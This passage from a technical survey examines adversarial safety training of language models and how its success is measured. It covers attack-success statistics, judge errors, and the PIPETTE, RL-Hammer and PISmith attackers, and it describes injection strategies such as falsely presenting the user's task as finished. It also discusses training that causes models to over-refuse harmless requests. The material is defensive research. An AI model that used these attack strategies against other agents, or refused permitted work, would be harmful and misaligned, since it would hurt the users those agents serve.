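Ordinary data also needs to be balanced across subjects. In the *CHASE* experiments, adversarial training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of general conversation by 1.92 points. Most of the loss was in maths, science and the humanities, while coding and extracting information from text held up well. A developer could give more weight to ordinary examples from the subjects where scores fall most, but would first need to measure the model's usefulness in each subject.

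### Reward scale in reinforcement learning

Multiplying a loss by ten gives an example more influence, but multiplying a reward by ten may change nothing. In group relative policy optimisation, any positive constant $c$ cancels out of the advantage:

$$\frac{cR_i - c\mu}{c\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Instead, the developer has to either change the balance between parts of the reward or apply a weight after this calculation. For a similar reason, Sparrow's developers rescaled their reward scores to comparable ranges before adding them.

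In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a reward of +1 or −1 for safety plus +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task. An agent that is safe and useful gets 2, and one that is neither gets −2. An agent gets 0 if it refuses a legitimate task, or if it completes the task but also carries out the attack. If a group contains one attempt of each kind, the mean reward is 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the refusal.

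If safety counted three times as much, the four rewards would be 4 for safe and useful, 2 for the refusal, −2 for completing both tasks, and −4 for failing at everything. The refusal would then score above average, so training would make it more likely. Changing the reward scale can therefore cause overrefusal even if the training tasks stay the same. Wang and colleagues compared no variants that change this balance, so equal weighting remains a reasonable but untested habit.

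What they did test is a weight for each task. An attacker model writes several tasks from the same starting point, and the agent attempts each one several times. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on task $k$ and $\bar\sigma$ is the mean of these deviations, the weight is

$$w_k = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_k - \bar\sigma}{\max_j |\sigma_j - \bar\sigma|}.$$

For example, if three tasks have standard deviations of 0, 1 and 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The agent might fail the first task every time. The attacker earns its highest reward for such a task, but the agent learns nothing from it. Halving the task's weight gives the attacker less reason to write more like it.

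Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with these weights applied to the attacker's training, the agent's training, both, or neither. The table shows attack success on two safety tests, a score that combines task completion with resistance to attack, and accuracy on two tests of ordinary agent work. All figures except the combined score are percentages.

| Weights applied to | Attack success: Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success: MCP Security Bench | Combined score | Planning tasks | Tool-use tasks |
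|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.9 | 32.9 | 41.5 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| Attacker only | 14.1 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| Agent only | 15.5 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Both | 17.8 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

Weighting both improved every measure over weighting neither. Weighting only the attacker produced the lowest attack success rates but also the worst planning, which may explain some of the failed attacks. Weighting both gave a much more capable agent with only slightly less protection, but a developer who chose weights by attack success alone would have picked the attacker-only version.

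## Testing the trained model on unseen attacks

The attack success rate of a retrained model depends on which attacks the tester uses. A model that resists new attacks similar to those it was trained on may still fail against a different kind. Knowing how much the test attacks differed from the training attacks helps when comparing rates.

### Four degrees of unseen attack

Suppose an attacker model has written stories that try to get share recommendations out of the target model, and the developer has trained the target on them. A later attack can be unseen to four degrees:

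- New wording: the same attacker model writes more stories about shares.
- New task or rule: the stories ask for something else that the rules forbid, such as a medical diagnosis.
- New strategy: the attacker drops the stories and leads up to the request over a long conversation.
- Adaptive attacker: someone attacks the retrained model itself, sees which attempts fail and revises them.

A test can combine these. For example, PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its attacks, is both a new strategy and an adaptive attacker for a model trained only on token search. The list isn't ordered by difficulty, since a poorly executed new strategy may work less often than a well-developed old one.

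Training that improves a model's resistance to reworded attacks may not improve its resistance to attacks that differ more from the training examples, because the model can learn to refuse based on something other than the forbidden request. A model that learns to refuse any story about shares will resist new wording but not a story about medicine. One that learns to refuse all stories will also resist the medical story, but not an attack made through a long conversation. A test on new wording can't distinguish either model from one that recognises the forbidden request in any form. An adaptive attacker can look for the cue that triggers a refusal and remove it.

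The same point can be put mathematically. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training attacks, $Q$ the distribution of the test attacks, and $v_P$ and $v_Q$ the model's violation rates on them. Then

$$|v_P - v_Q| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of attacks. If the distance is 0.05, a model with a violation rate of 2% on $P$ has a rate of at most 7% on $Q$. But if every test attack uses a strategy absent from training, the distance is 1, and the bound allows any violation rate at all.

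Hu and colleagues proved a similar bound for a training method that generates prompts with a model meant to imitate what people write. The guarantee weakens as the generated prompts differ more from what people write, and nobody can measure how far they are from the prompts of future attackers. An adaptive attacker also changes $Q$ in response to the retrained model.

### Attempts and tasks

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that before comparing attack success rates, testers should specify what counts as a success, which harmful requests the attacker pursues, and what the attacker is allowed to do. The last includes the number of attempts, which can change the success rate enormously.

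If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Retraining can therefore look very effective when measured per attempt but almost useless when measured per task. For example, if retraining cuts the success rate per attempt, $p$, from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts only falls from practically 100% to 99.3%.

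Researchers have compared attack success rates that measure different things. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established token search had 31%. The new attack sampled 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the token search sampled only one. An attack that works on 1% of answers would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

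They also sent Llama-2-7B 160 requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a violation. Another group had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 attempts but a different judge.

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. If every task has a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed on 63% of tasks. If one task in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed on only 10% of tasks.

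Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied how randomly Llama-2 chose its words. The average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose much more, because requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. A tester should therefore report both rates, and preferably also how success varies between tasks.

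### Tests without a single success

If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be above zero. A rate of $p$ would produce $n$ failures in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the attack success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% takes about 6,000 attempts without a success.

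Repeated attempts at the same task are weaker evidence than attempts at different tasks. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and all 1,000 fail, the tester can conclude that ten attempts would succeed on at most about 3% of similar tasks. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,000 different tasks. These limits apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test, so 6,000 failed attacks that use stories are no evidence about attacks that use long conversations.

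### Judge errors in a before-and-after test

Let $v$ be the true violation rate, $t$ the share of violations that the judge flags and $f$ the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$m = t\,v + f\,(1-v).$$

Suppose the judge flags 90% of responses that break the rules ($t$) and 5% of those that don't ($f$). If retraining reduces the true violation rate from 40% to 1%, the measured rate falls from 39% to 5.9%, and about 85% of the violations the judge still records are false alarms. A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ can calculate the true rate $v$ from the measured rate $m$ with $v = (m-f)/(t-f)$.

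The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true violation rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags 76% of violations and 16% of acceptable outputs from one system, but 90% and 30% from the other.

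Retraining can change a judge's accuracy because it alters how the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on outputs from other models and defences. A developer should therefore have people label a sample of outputs from both the original and the retrained model.

A small scoring error can have a large effect on results. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent the same 250 attack prompts to seven open models. A simple program counted an answer as a violation unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. The measured attack success rate was 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But the phrases on the list used only straight apostrophes, so the program counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals as violations because they used curly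 ones. Those 49 refusals account for about 20 of the 24 percentage points between the two models.

A judge model that read the content put the violation rates at 17.2% and 18.4%, but it counted partly harmful answers as violations and rated only 0.4% of Llama-3.1's answers as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated either judge against human labels, and a non-expert found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check.

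Some requests written to violate a policy don't clearly violate it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another group had written to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The ten came from the same set of 160 requests that Llama-2 often answered when asked repeatedly, so some of those answers probably broke no reasonable rule.

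### Leakage between training and test data

A test on unseen attacks is valid only if the attacks were not used in training, which is hard to ensure because researchers share a few public collections of harmful requests. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) note in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* that 45% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench come from two older collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Hu and colleagues trained on attacks made from HarmBench and tested with JailbreakBench, so some of their test requests may not have been new.

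Commercial developers may also have trained on the published requests. GPT-4o refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests when Addepalli and colleagues sent each one once, and only three drew any harmful answer when they sent each one 100 times with some randomness. They therefore suspect that the requests were in GPT-4o's training data.

Leakage also affects overrefusal tests. Hu and colleagues compared several defences for Llama-3-8B on XSTest, the set of harmless requests with alarming wording. The model answered 67.2% of them with a defence called circuit breakers and 44% to 46% with three other published methods. But the training data for circuit breakers had included XSTest, so the researchers did not count the higher rate as a genuine advantage.

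### Overrefusal beside attack success

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers usually report some measure of usefulness as well. Many of these measures don't detect overrefusal. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, plain continuous adversarial training hardly changed Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (63.8% to 63.7%), but the share of requests it answered on XSTest, a test for overrefusal, fell from 66.0% to 46.4%.

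### From short suffixes to longer ones

A token search usually adds its string to the request as a suffix. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but they take more computation to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied whether training on short suffixes also protects against long ones.

They began with a theorem about a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. It reads $N$ examples of a linear relationship and predicts the value for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. The system is trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and tested against $M_{\text{test}}$.

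The original training problem was too tangled to solve exactly, so the researchers replaced its loss with an upper bound that they could solve. They worked out which weights the training converges to, and showed that the prediction error $R$ of these weights under attack satisfies

$$R \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

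Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input, and $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. The last term depends on the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffix is enough to keep this term the same.

The result is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that the error grows in this way. The first two terms also stay the same however long the training suffixes are. And the theorem is about errors in predicting a number, which is a very different task from refusing a harmful request.

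Fu and colleagues trained five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on attack suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including against 120-token suffixes. For Vicuna-7B, one of the five models, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for training on 50-token suffixes.

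When the test used the same token search as training, attack success rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, and the correlations were above 0.7. This agrees with the theorem, although a correlation alone can't confirm the exact square root.

The researchers also tested four other programs that search for or generate suffixes. In most cases, two almost never succeeded against the trained models. For the other two, the relationship with length was clear on some models and absent on others, where attack success stayed at or below 50%.

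Training reduced the success rates of two attacks that use no suffix, DeepInception and PAIR, by very different amounts. DeepInception's rate fell from 76% on Vicuna-7B and 89% on Qwen2.5-7B to zero on both models once the training suffixes had 20 tokens. PAIR's rate fell from 84% to between 42% and 55% on Vicuna and from 71% to between 17% and 26% on Qwen. Longer training suffixes brought no clear improvement against PAIR, though with only 100 test requests, a difference of several percentage points could be due to chance.

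Training on one strategy can therefore protect a model against another, but the suffix results gave no way to predict which of these two attacks would still work. The trained models also became less useful, though they still answered ordinary instructions about as well as an older OpenAI model, or better.

### R2D2 and attacks of a different kind

Mazeika and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of transfer in *HarmBench* (2024). They trained Mistral-7B with their method R2D2, which keeps updating a pool of old attacks. The pool held 180 attacks, all generated by the same token search, and the correct response to each was a fixed refusal. They compared the trained model with Zephyr-7B, which another group had trained from the same base model without safety training. The table gives the percentage of each attack method's final prompts that succeeded.

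| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token search, as in training | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN, which evolves such templates | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| TAP prompts prepared on GPT-4 | 69.3 | 54.3 |

The token search ran again on the retrained model, so R2D2 withstood an adaptive attacker as long as the attacker used the strategy it had trained against. It gained much less protection against PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts and also adapt them to the target. Most of this difference came from the unfamiliar strategy rather than the adaptation, since TAP prompts prepared on GPT-4, without any feedback from R2D2, still succeeded 54.3% of the time.

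The table probably overstates what the training attacks achieved. Without a jailbreak, Zephyr complied with 83% of the simplest harmful requests, compared with 1% for R2D2. Ordinary refusal training would presumably have produced much of that improvement, and some of the improvement against jailbreaks too. R2D2 also did much worse when a harmful request came with a supporting text, such as a voter's profile for targeted persuasion. It complied with 48% of those requests even without a jailbreak.

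Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several kinds of attack. They reported that R2D2 scored 6.0 on a conversation test, compared with 6.5 for the company's own chat version of Mistral. This test did not reveal the overrefusal that Xhonneux and colleagues later found.

### Trained defences in 2026

Newer defences resist more attack strategies but can still leave a large gap in protection. Hu and colleagues tested several trained versions of Llama-3-8B on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. One of the attacks used natural-sounding prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text instead of only continuing it. They had also used this model to make training data for their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), which combines such prompts with continuous adversarial training.

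In the table, attack success is the percentage of requests for which the attack worked at least once. "Any" counts requests for which at least one attack worked, including a fifth attack that only repeats the plain request. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest requests the model answered.

| Training | Token search | PAIR | Random edits | Natural prompts | Any | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
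| None of the below | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Continuous and token search | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Natural prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Continuous training uses no attack text, so every attack in the table was a new strategy for the model trained only this way. It resisted three of them well, but natural prompts still succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests. The model trained only on natural prompts was vulnerable to random edits, which also succeeded on 88 requests. A tester who left out either of these attacks would have thought that one of the models was fairly secure.

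DAT's 36% is a real improvement, but it doesn't measure resistance to unseen strategies. DAT had trained on natural prompts from the same generator, so only the wording and most of the tasks in the test prompts were new to it. DAT did about as well as continuous training alone against the strategies absent from its training data. It seems to have corrected a known weakness without introducing another among the attacks tested.

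Results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar. The share of requests for which at least one attack worked was 93% after continuous training, 75% after training that added token search, and 18% after DAT. The model answered 74.8% of XSTest requests before training, and 54.4%, 38.8% and 46.4% after the three kinds of training, respectively.

The natural prompts are dangerous partly because an attacker could prepare them without access to the retrained model. Hu and colleagues generated prompts against the original Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models, two of which had defences. These prompts worked more often than token-search strings or random edits made in the same way.

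### Rephrasings, languages and long conversations

Addepalli and colleagues tested how well ordinary safety training generalizes to natural rephrasings. They used language models to write 1,000 related questions for each JailbreakBench request, without telling the models to look for a jailbreak. GPT-4o, which had refused every original request when asked once, gave a harmful answer to at least one related question for 89 of the 100 requests. With paraphrases of the original requests instead of related questions, it did so for 67.

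Only about 3.6% of the related questions drew a harmful answer from GPT-4o, and these successes were concentrated in certain requests. Of the 100 requests, 11 never produced a harmful answer, while eight produced at least 100 each. If the success rate had been the same for every request and the attempts independent, 1,000 attempts per request would have succeeded at least once on practically all of them. The standard formula would therefore have overstated the risk for the less vulnerable requests.

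The 89% figure may also include answers to questions that were milder than the original requests. The judge evaluated the new question and the answer without the original request, and a related question can lose some of the original's harmful purpose. On GPT-3.5, attack success fell as the researchers required the question to stay closer to the original, but it was still near 80% at a fairly high level of similarity. These models had received their developers' usual safety training, and the test doesn't show how much training on generated attacks would have helped.

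There is less evidence on attacks in other languages. Hu and colleagues name translation as a simple way to get past trained defences, but they did not test it. Niloy and Rahaman grouped foreign-language requests with ciphers and altered spellings, so their figures don't show how well translation alone works. Across their seven models, 62.3% of the attacks in this group drew a harmful or partly harmful answer, but only 7.1% drew a fully harmful one.

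A model can also pass a safety test in another language only because it doesn't understand the translated requests, and it may give harmful answers once its language skills improve. A tester can check the model's understanding by translating harmless requests too and seeing whether it answers them properly.

Long conversations give the attacker more opportunities. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that build up context over several messages and gradually steer the model towards forbidden content. No single message needs to look like the single-message attacks in a training set. In the Microsoft experiments described earlier, attackers allowed five messages achieved more of their goals than attackers limited to one.

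Xu and colleagues place DeepInception in this group, so its fall to zero after suffix training is encouraging. But it is weak evidence about long conversations in general, because attacks in this group steer the model in very different ways.

### Attackers that adapt to the retrained model

Xu and colleagues say defences lag behind attacks partly because an attacker needs only one weakness. Fixed test attacks can't show how easily someone could find a new weakness in the retrained model. An experiment in *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) measured both this and the model's resistance to fixed attacks.

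Researchers trained an attacker model to add readable text to harmful requests, generated 2,000 attacks against each of two target models, and fine-tuned the targets to refuse them. The same attacker then attacked the fine-tuned targets with requests it had not trained on. Attack success is given as a percentage, both per attempt and per task, with six attempts per task.

| Model | By attempt: before | After | By task: before | After | MMLU: before | After |
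|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 43.3 | 0.9 | 81.8 | 3.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 1.9 | 59.4 | 59.1 |

Retraining looks almost completely successful against the fixed attacker. Mistral's result of zero comes from one attempt on each of 104 requests, so the true rate could still have been about 3%. Six other attempts did succeed, on two of the requests.

Paulus and colleagues then trained the attacker further on each retrained model. After that, it succeeded roughly a third as often as it had against the original model. On Vicuna, the attacker's success rate per attempt had fallen almost fiftyfold before this further training, so most of the apparent protection depended on the attacker not adapting. A threefold reduction is still useful, but in this test the attacker kept its old strategy of adding readable text.

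Two features of the experiment may have made the retrained models look better than they were. The researchers judged success mainly by searching for refusal phrases, and they found that this method had counted an answer as a refusal when it opened with "I'm sorry" and then gave harmful details. Retraining taught the models to begin with such phrases, so this error could have become more common. MMLU also does not measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

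Adaptive attacks have since weakened many published defences. But an adaptive test is only as strong as the attacker the tester can build. For example, SecOPD's low attack success rate did not stay low against another group's attack programs on other tasks. Developers who report adaptive test results should also state how many attempts the attacker had, what it could see of the model's responses, and whether it could use the model's weights.

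## The number and the variety of training attacks

An attacker model can produce thousands of successful attacks in one run, but training on more attacks may not make the target model more robust. Seven thousand successful attacks might use many strategies, or they might all be rewordings of one strategy, which would give the target model little practice against any other.

### RL-Hammer and PISmith as sources of training data

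In the PIPETTE study, He and colleagues compared two collections of prompt injections, which they built by running two attacker models on the same 560 agent tasks and saving every injection that worked. The attackers were RL-Hammer, from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), and PISmith, from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Both learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the agent carries out the injected task.

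They used these two collections in the comparison of supervised training and reinforcement learning described earlier, where they tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unseen attacks. One of these, ChatInject, is a fixed attack that imitates chat messages. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, revise their injections over about 250 attempts per task. The table separates the results by collection, and its last two columns give the highest success rate of the three attacks, counted by task.

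| Model | Attacker | Training tasks hijacked | Attacks collected | Worst rate after reinforcement learning | Worst rate after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

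On Qwen, PISmith hijacked twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left the model much easier to hijack than reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave worse results than RL-Hammer's in both Llama settings, but better results in supervised training on Qwen.

"Three of four settings" sounds stronger than it is. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so every difference except the largest comes to one or two tasks. The two Llama collections were also nearly the same size, so those settings hardly test whether a larger collection helps. The finding rests mainly on Qwen with reinforcement learning, where attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks after training on PISmith's data and 11 of 40 after training on RL-Hammer's. If the two sets of tasks were independent, the standard error of the 20-point difference would be

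$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40} + \frac{0.275 \times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.106,$$

or about 11 points. The 95% interval then runs from roughly −1 to 41 points, which just includes no difference at all.

Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test would be more appropriate, and its result depends on which tasks each model failed. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the 11 failures were all among the 19, and about 20% of the time if the two sets didn't overlap. He et al. report the rates but not the overlap or the range across repeated training runs.

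They also chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B on them. This makes the tasks a good stress test, but the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on ordinary agent tasks.

The collections differed in both size and the number of attempts used to produce them. RL-Hammer made 32 attempts each time it drew a task and PISmith made 16, for totals of 32,000 and 16,000. The study is good evidence that more successful attacks don't guarantee more protection, but weaker evidence that PISmith's attacks were worse training data.

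### Why trained attackers repeat one strategy

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to vary its attacks. Suppose each success earns a reward of 1, and one strategy works on 80% of tasks and another on 60%. Always using the first earns 0.8 on average, while alternating between them earns 0.7, so training favours repetition.

Well-defended targets make this worse. Yin and colleagues describe how an attacker that rarely succeeds learns to imitate whatever its few successes had in common. Its attempts become more alike, so it is less likely to find a different strategy. Eventually all the attempts in a group look the same and earn the same reward, so the attacker stops learning.

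PISmith counters this with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next token is. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because otherwise the attacker could drift into gibberish. Its strength is

$$\beta(\bar r) = \beta_{\text{base}} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{base}})\,\max\!\Big(0, \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward and $\tau$ is a threshold. The bonus is strongest when nothing works and falls to its base level once the average reward reaches $\tau$. PISmith also gives rare successes extra influence on training, up to several times the usual amount.

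These changes help the attacker find a strategy that works, but He and colleagues point out that the pressure to explore weakens as soon as the attacker has found one. Entropy also depends on word choice. An attack with 20 places where either of two synonyms would do has $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible wordings, all using the same strategy.

Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer converged on a single pattern for very different goals. In one run it put polite sentences before and after the injected instruction, so a fixed template would have done as well as the attacker model. Other random seeds led to other patterns, so running several attackers from different seeds is one way to get some variety, though it takes several times as much compute.

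They also tried rewarding a single attacker for variety. They measured the similarity of its attacks by shared word sequences, by two comparisons of embeddings, and by asking a judge model. The attacker improved its score on each measure while still succeeding on at least 97% of test tasks, but the researchers read the attacks and found that most used the same underlying strategy.

The attacker changed capitalization and phrasing when it was rewarded for using different words. When rewarded for different embeddings, it put an irrelevant question before the same injection. When the judge supplied the reward, the judge's similarity rating fell from 0.96 to zero but embedding similarity barely changed (0.65 to 0.66), so the attacker had apparently learned what the judge rated as different.

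How quickly attacks narrow can vary between runs. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a jailbreak attacker three times, rewarding only success. After 24 updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value, while the success rate of first attempts had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the distance first grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value, so an early check would have suggested that the attacks were becoming more varied. The reward did not depend on distance, so it gave the attacker no incentive to inflate it. Still, the fall could reflect more uniform wording as well as fewer strategies.

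A developer can reduce the effect of repetition by weighting each strategy equally in training, but this doesn't add strategies the attacker didn't find.

### PIPETTE's strategy dictionary

He and colleagues wanted to reward the attacker more for a new strategy than for new wording. This requires a description of the strategy separate from the text of the attack.

The attacker, PIPETTE-Red, passes each successful injection to a small language model, which describes how the injection diverts the agent without including details such as account numbers. For example, a description might be that the injection falsely presents the user's task as finished and then gives new instructions, or that it presents the injected task as an item on the agent's own to-do list. An injection can contain several strategies and so produce several descriptions.

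An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, which becomes one column of a matrix $X$. The program then looks for a dictionary $D$ with 32 columns and a table of coefficients $\Gamma$ that solve

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|X - D\Gamma\|^2 + \alpha \sum_{k,j} |\Gamma_{kj}|.$$

The first term is small when mixtures of dictionary columns reproduce the descriptions accurately. The second term penalizes using many columns at once, so each description becomes a mixture of a few. The columns therefore tend to capture elements that recur across many attacks. A language model names each column by reading the descriptions most closely associated with it.

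To assess a new attack, the program finds the few dictionary entries that best reproduce its description. A judge model then rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the attack. The researchers rescale the rating to a number $E$ between 0 and 1. An old strategy in new words should score near 1, and a strategy missing from the dictionary near 0. The reward for coverage is

$$R_{\text{cov}} = S\,(1 - E),$$

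where $S$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. A successful attack with $E = 0.9$ earns 0.1, and one with $E = 0.2$ earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a method for jailbreaks over several messages, also limits its rewards for variety to attacks that are effective enough.

PIPETTE calculates separate advantages for success and coverage, then adds them with half as much weight on coverage. If all six attempts at a task succeed, they all get the same success reward, which provides no training signal. But the attempts with less familiar strategies still get a positive advantage from coverage, so the attacker keeps exploring on tasks it can already hijack every time.

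The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. It keeps the old descriptions and adds new ones only from attacks with $E$ below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If it held only recent attacks, the attacker could return to older strategies.

He and colleagues tested whether earlier attackers had stopped producing new strategies. They built growing dictionaries from each attacker's collection and scored how well these explained ChatInject attacks. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rebuilds and sometimes got worse. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. People have not checked the judge's ratings, so these scores only roughly measure the strategies covered.

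#### Retraining on PIPETTE's attacks

The researchers then repeated the four retraining experiments with PIPETTE's attacks. On Qwen, the highest attack success rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after supervised training. On Llama, the figures were 10.0% and 5.0%. All four rates were lower than those after training on either of the other collections. Across the four settings, attacks hijacked 15 of 160 tasks, compared with 33 after training on RL-Hammer's data and 43 after training on PISmith's.

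This is better evidence than the comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith, because the differences go in the same direction in all four settings and most of them are larger. But it doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of number, because PIPETTE both collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama) and hijacked the most training tasks (70.54% and 41.07%).

PIPETTE also drew more tasks per training step, 12 compared with four for the other attackers. Over 250 steps, it drew each training task more than five times on average, while the others drew each fewer than two times. Some of the improvement could come from covering more tasks. A cleaner test would retrain on the same number of attacks per task from each collection.

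### PIPETTE's defensive training

The second half of PIPETTE changes how the agent trains on the collected attacks. The agent first learns from 384 examples to make the checks described earlier. It then trains with reinforcement learning, in which a quarter of the tasks contain no attack. It earns rewards for the outcome and for making the checks, and each token also gets its own score.

The developer knows exactly where the injection is during training and can use this to work out which tokens it influenced. After the agent has written an answer, the program calculates the probability of each token $y_j$ twice. The first time, it adds a note $z^+$ telling the agent to ignore the injection. The second time, it adds a note $z^-$ telling the agent to obey it. With $H$ for everything the agent had read, the score is

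$$r_j = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^+, y_{<j})}{p_\theta(y_j \mid H, z^-, y_{<j})}.$$

Suppose the agent is summarising the page about savings accounts, which contains an instruction to recommend a fund. A word of the summary might have probability 0.6 with the first note and 0.1 with the second, for a score of $\log 6 \approx 1.8$. The first word of the recommendation might have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, for a score of $\log 0.02 \approx -3.9$. PIPETTE subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the token's advantage, which still depends mostly on the outcome of the whole task.

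SecOPD also scores tokens, but it compares the attacked page with a copy without the injection. PIPETTE's two notes quote the injection in the same format, which should cancel out any effect of the format.

Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before any training. After training on the same PIPETTE attacks, it completed 29.9% with supervised fine-tuning, 35.1% with reinforcement learning using the outcome reward alone, and 41.2% with the full defensive training. Qwen3-4B followed the same pattern. It completed 58.8% after supervised fine-tuning and slightly more with the outcome reward alone, but it outperformed the original model only with the full training. Because there were only 97 ordinary tasks, the apparent gains over the original models amount to one task for Llama and three for Qwen3-4B, so the safer conclusion is that the full training avoided the usual loss.

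The next table shows the results, in percent, of testing the complete method against the two adaptive attacks on the 40 selected tasks. "User tasks" is the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the genetic search attack.

| Model | Added training | Attack success: TAP | Attack success: genetic search | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
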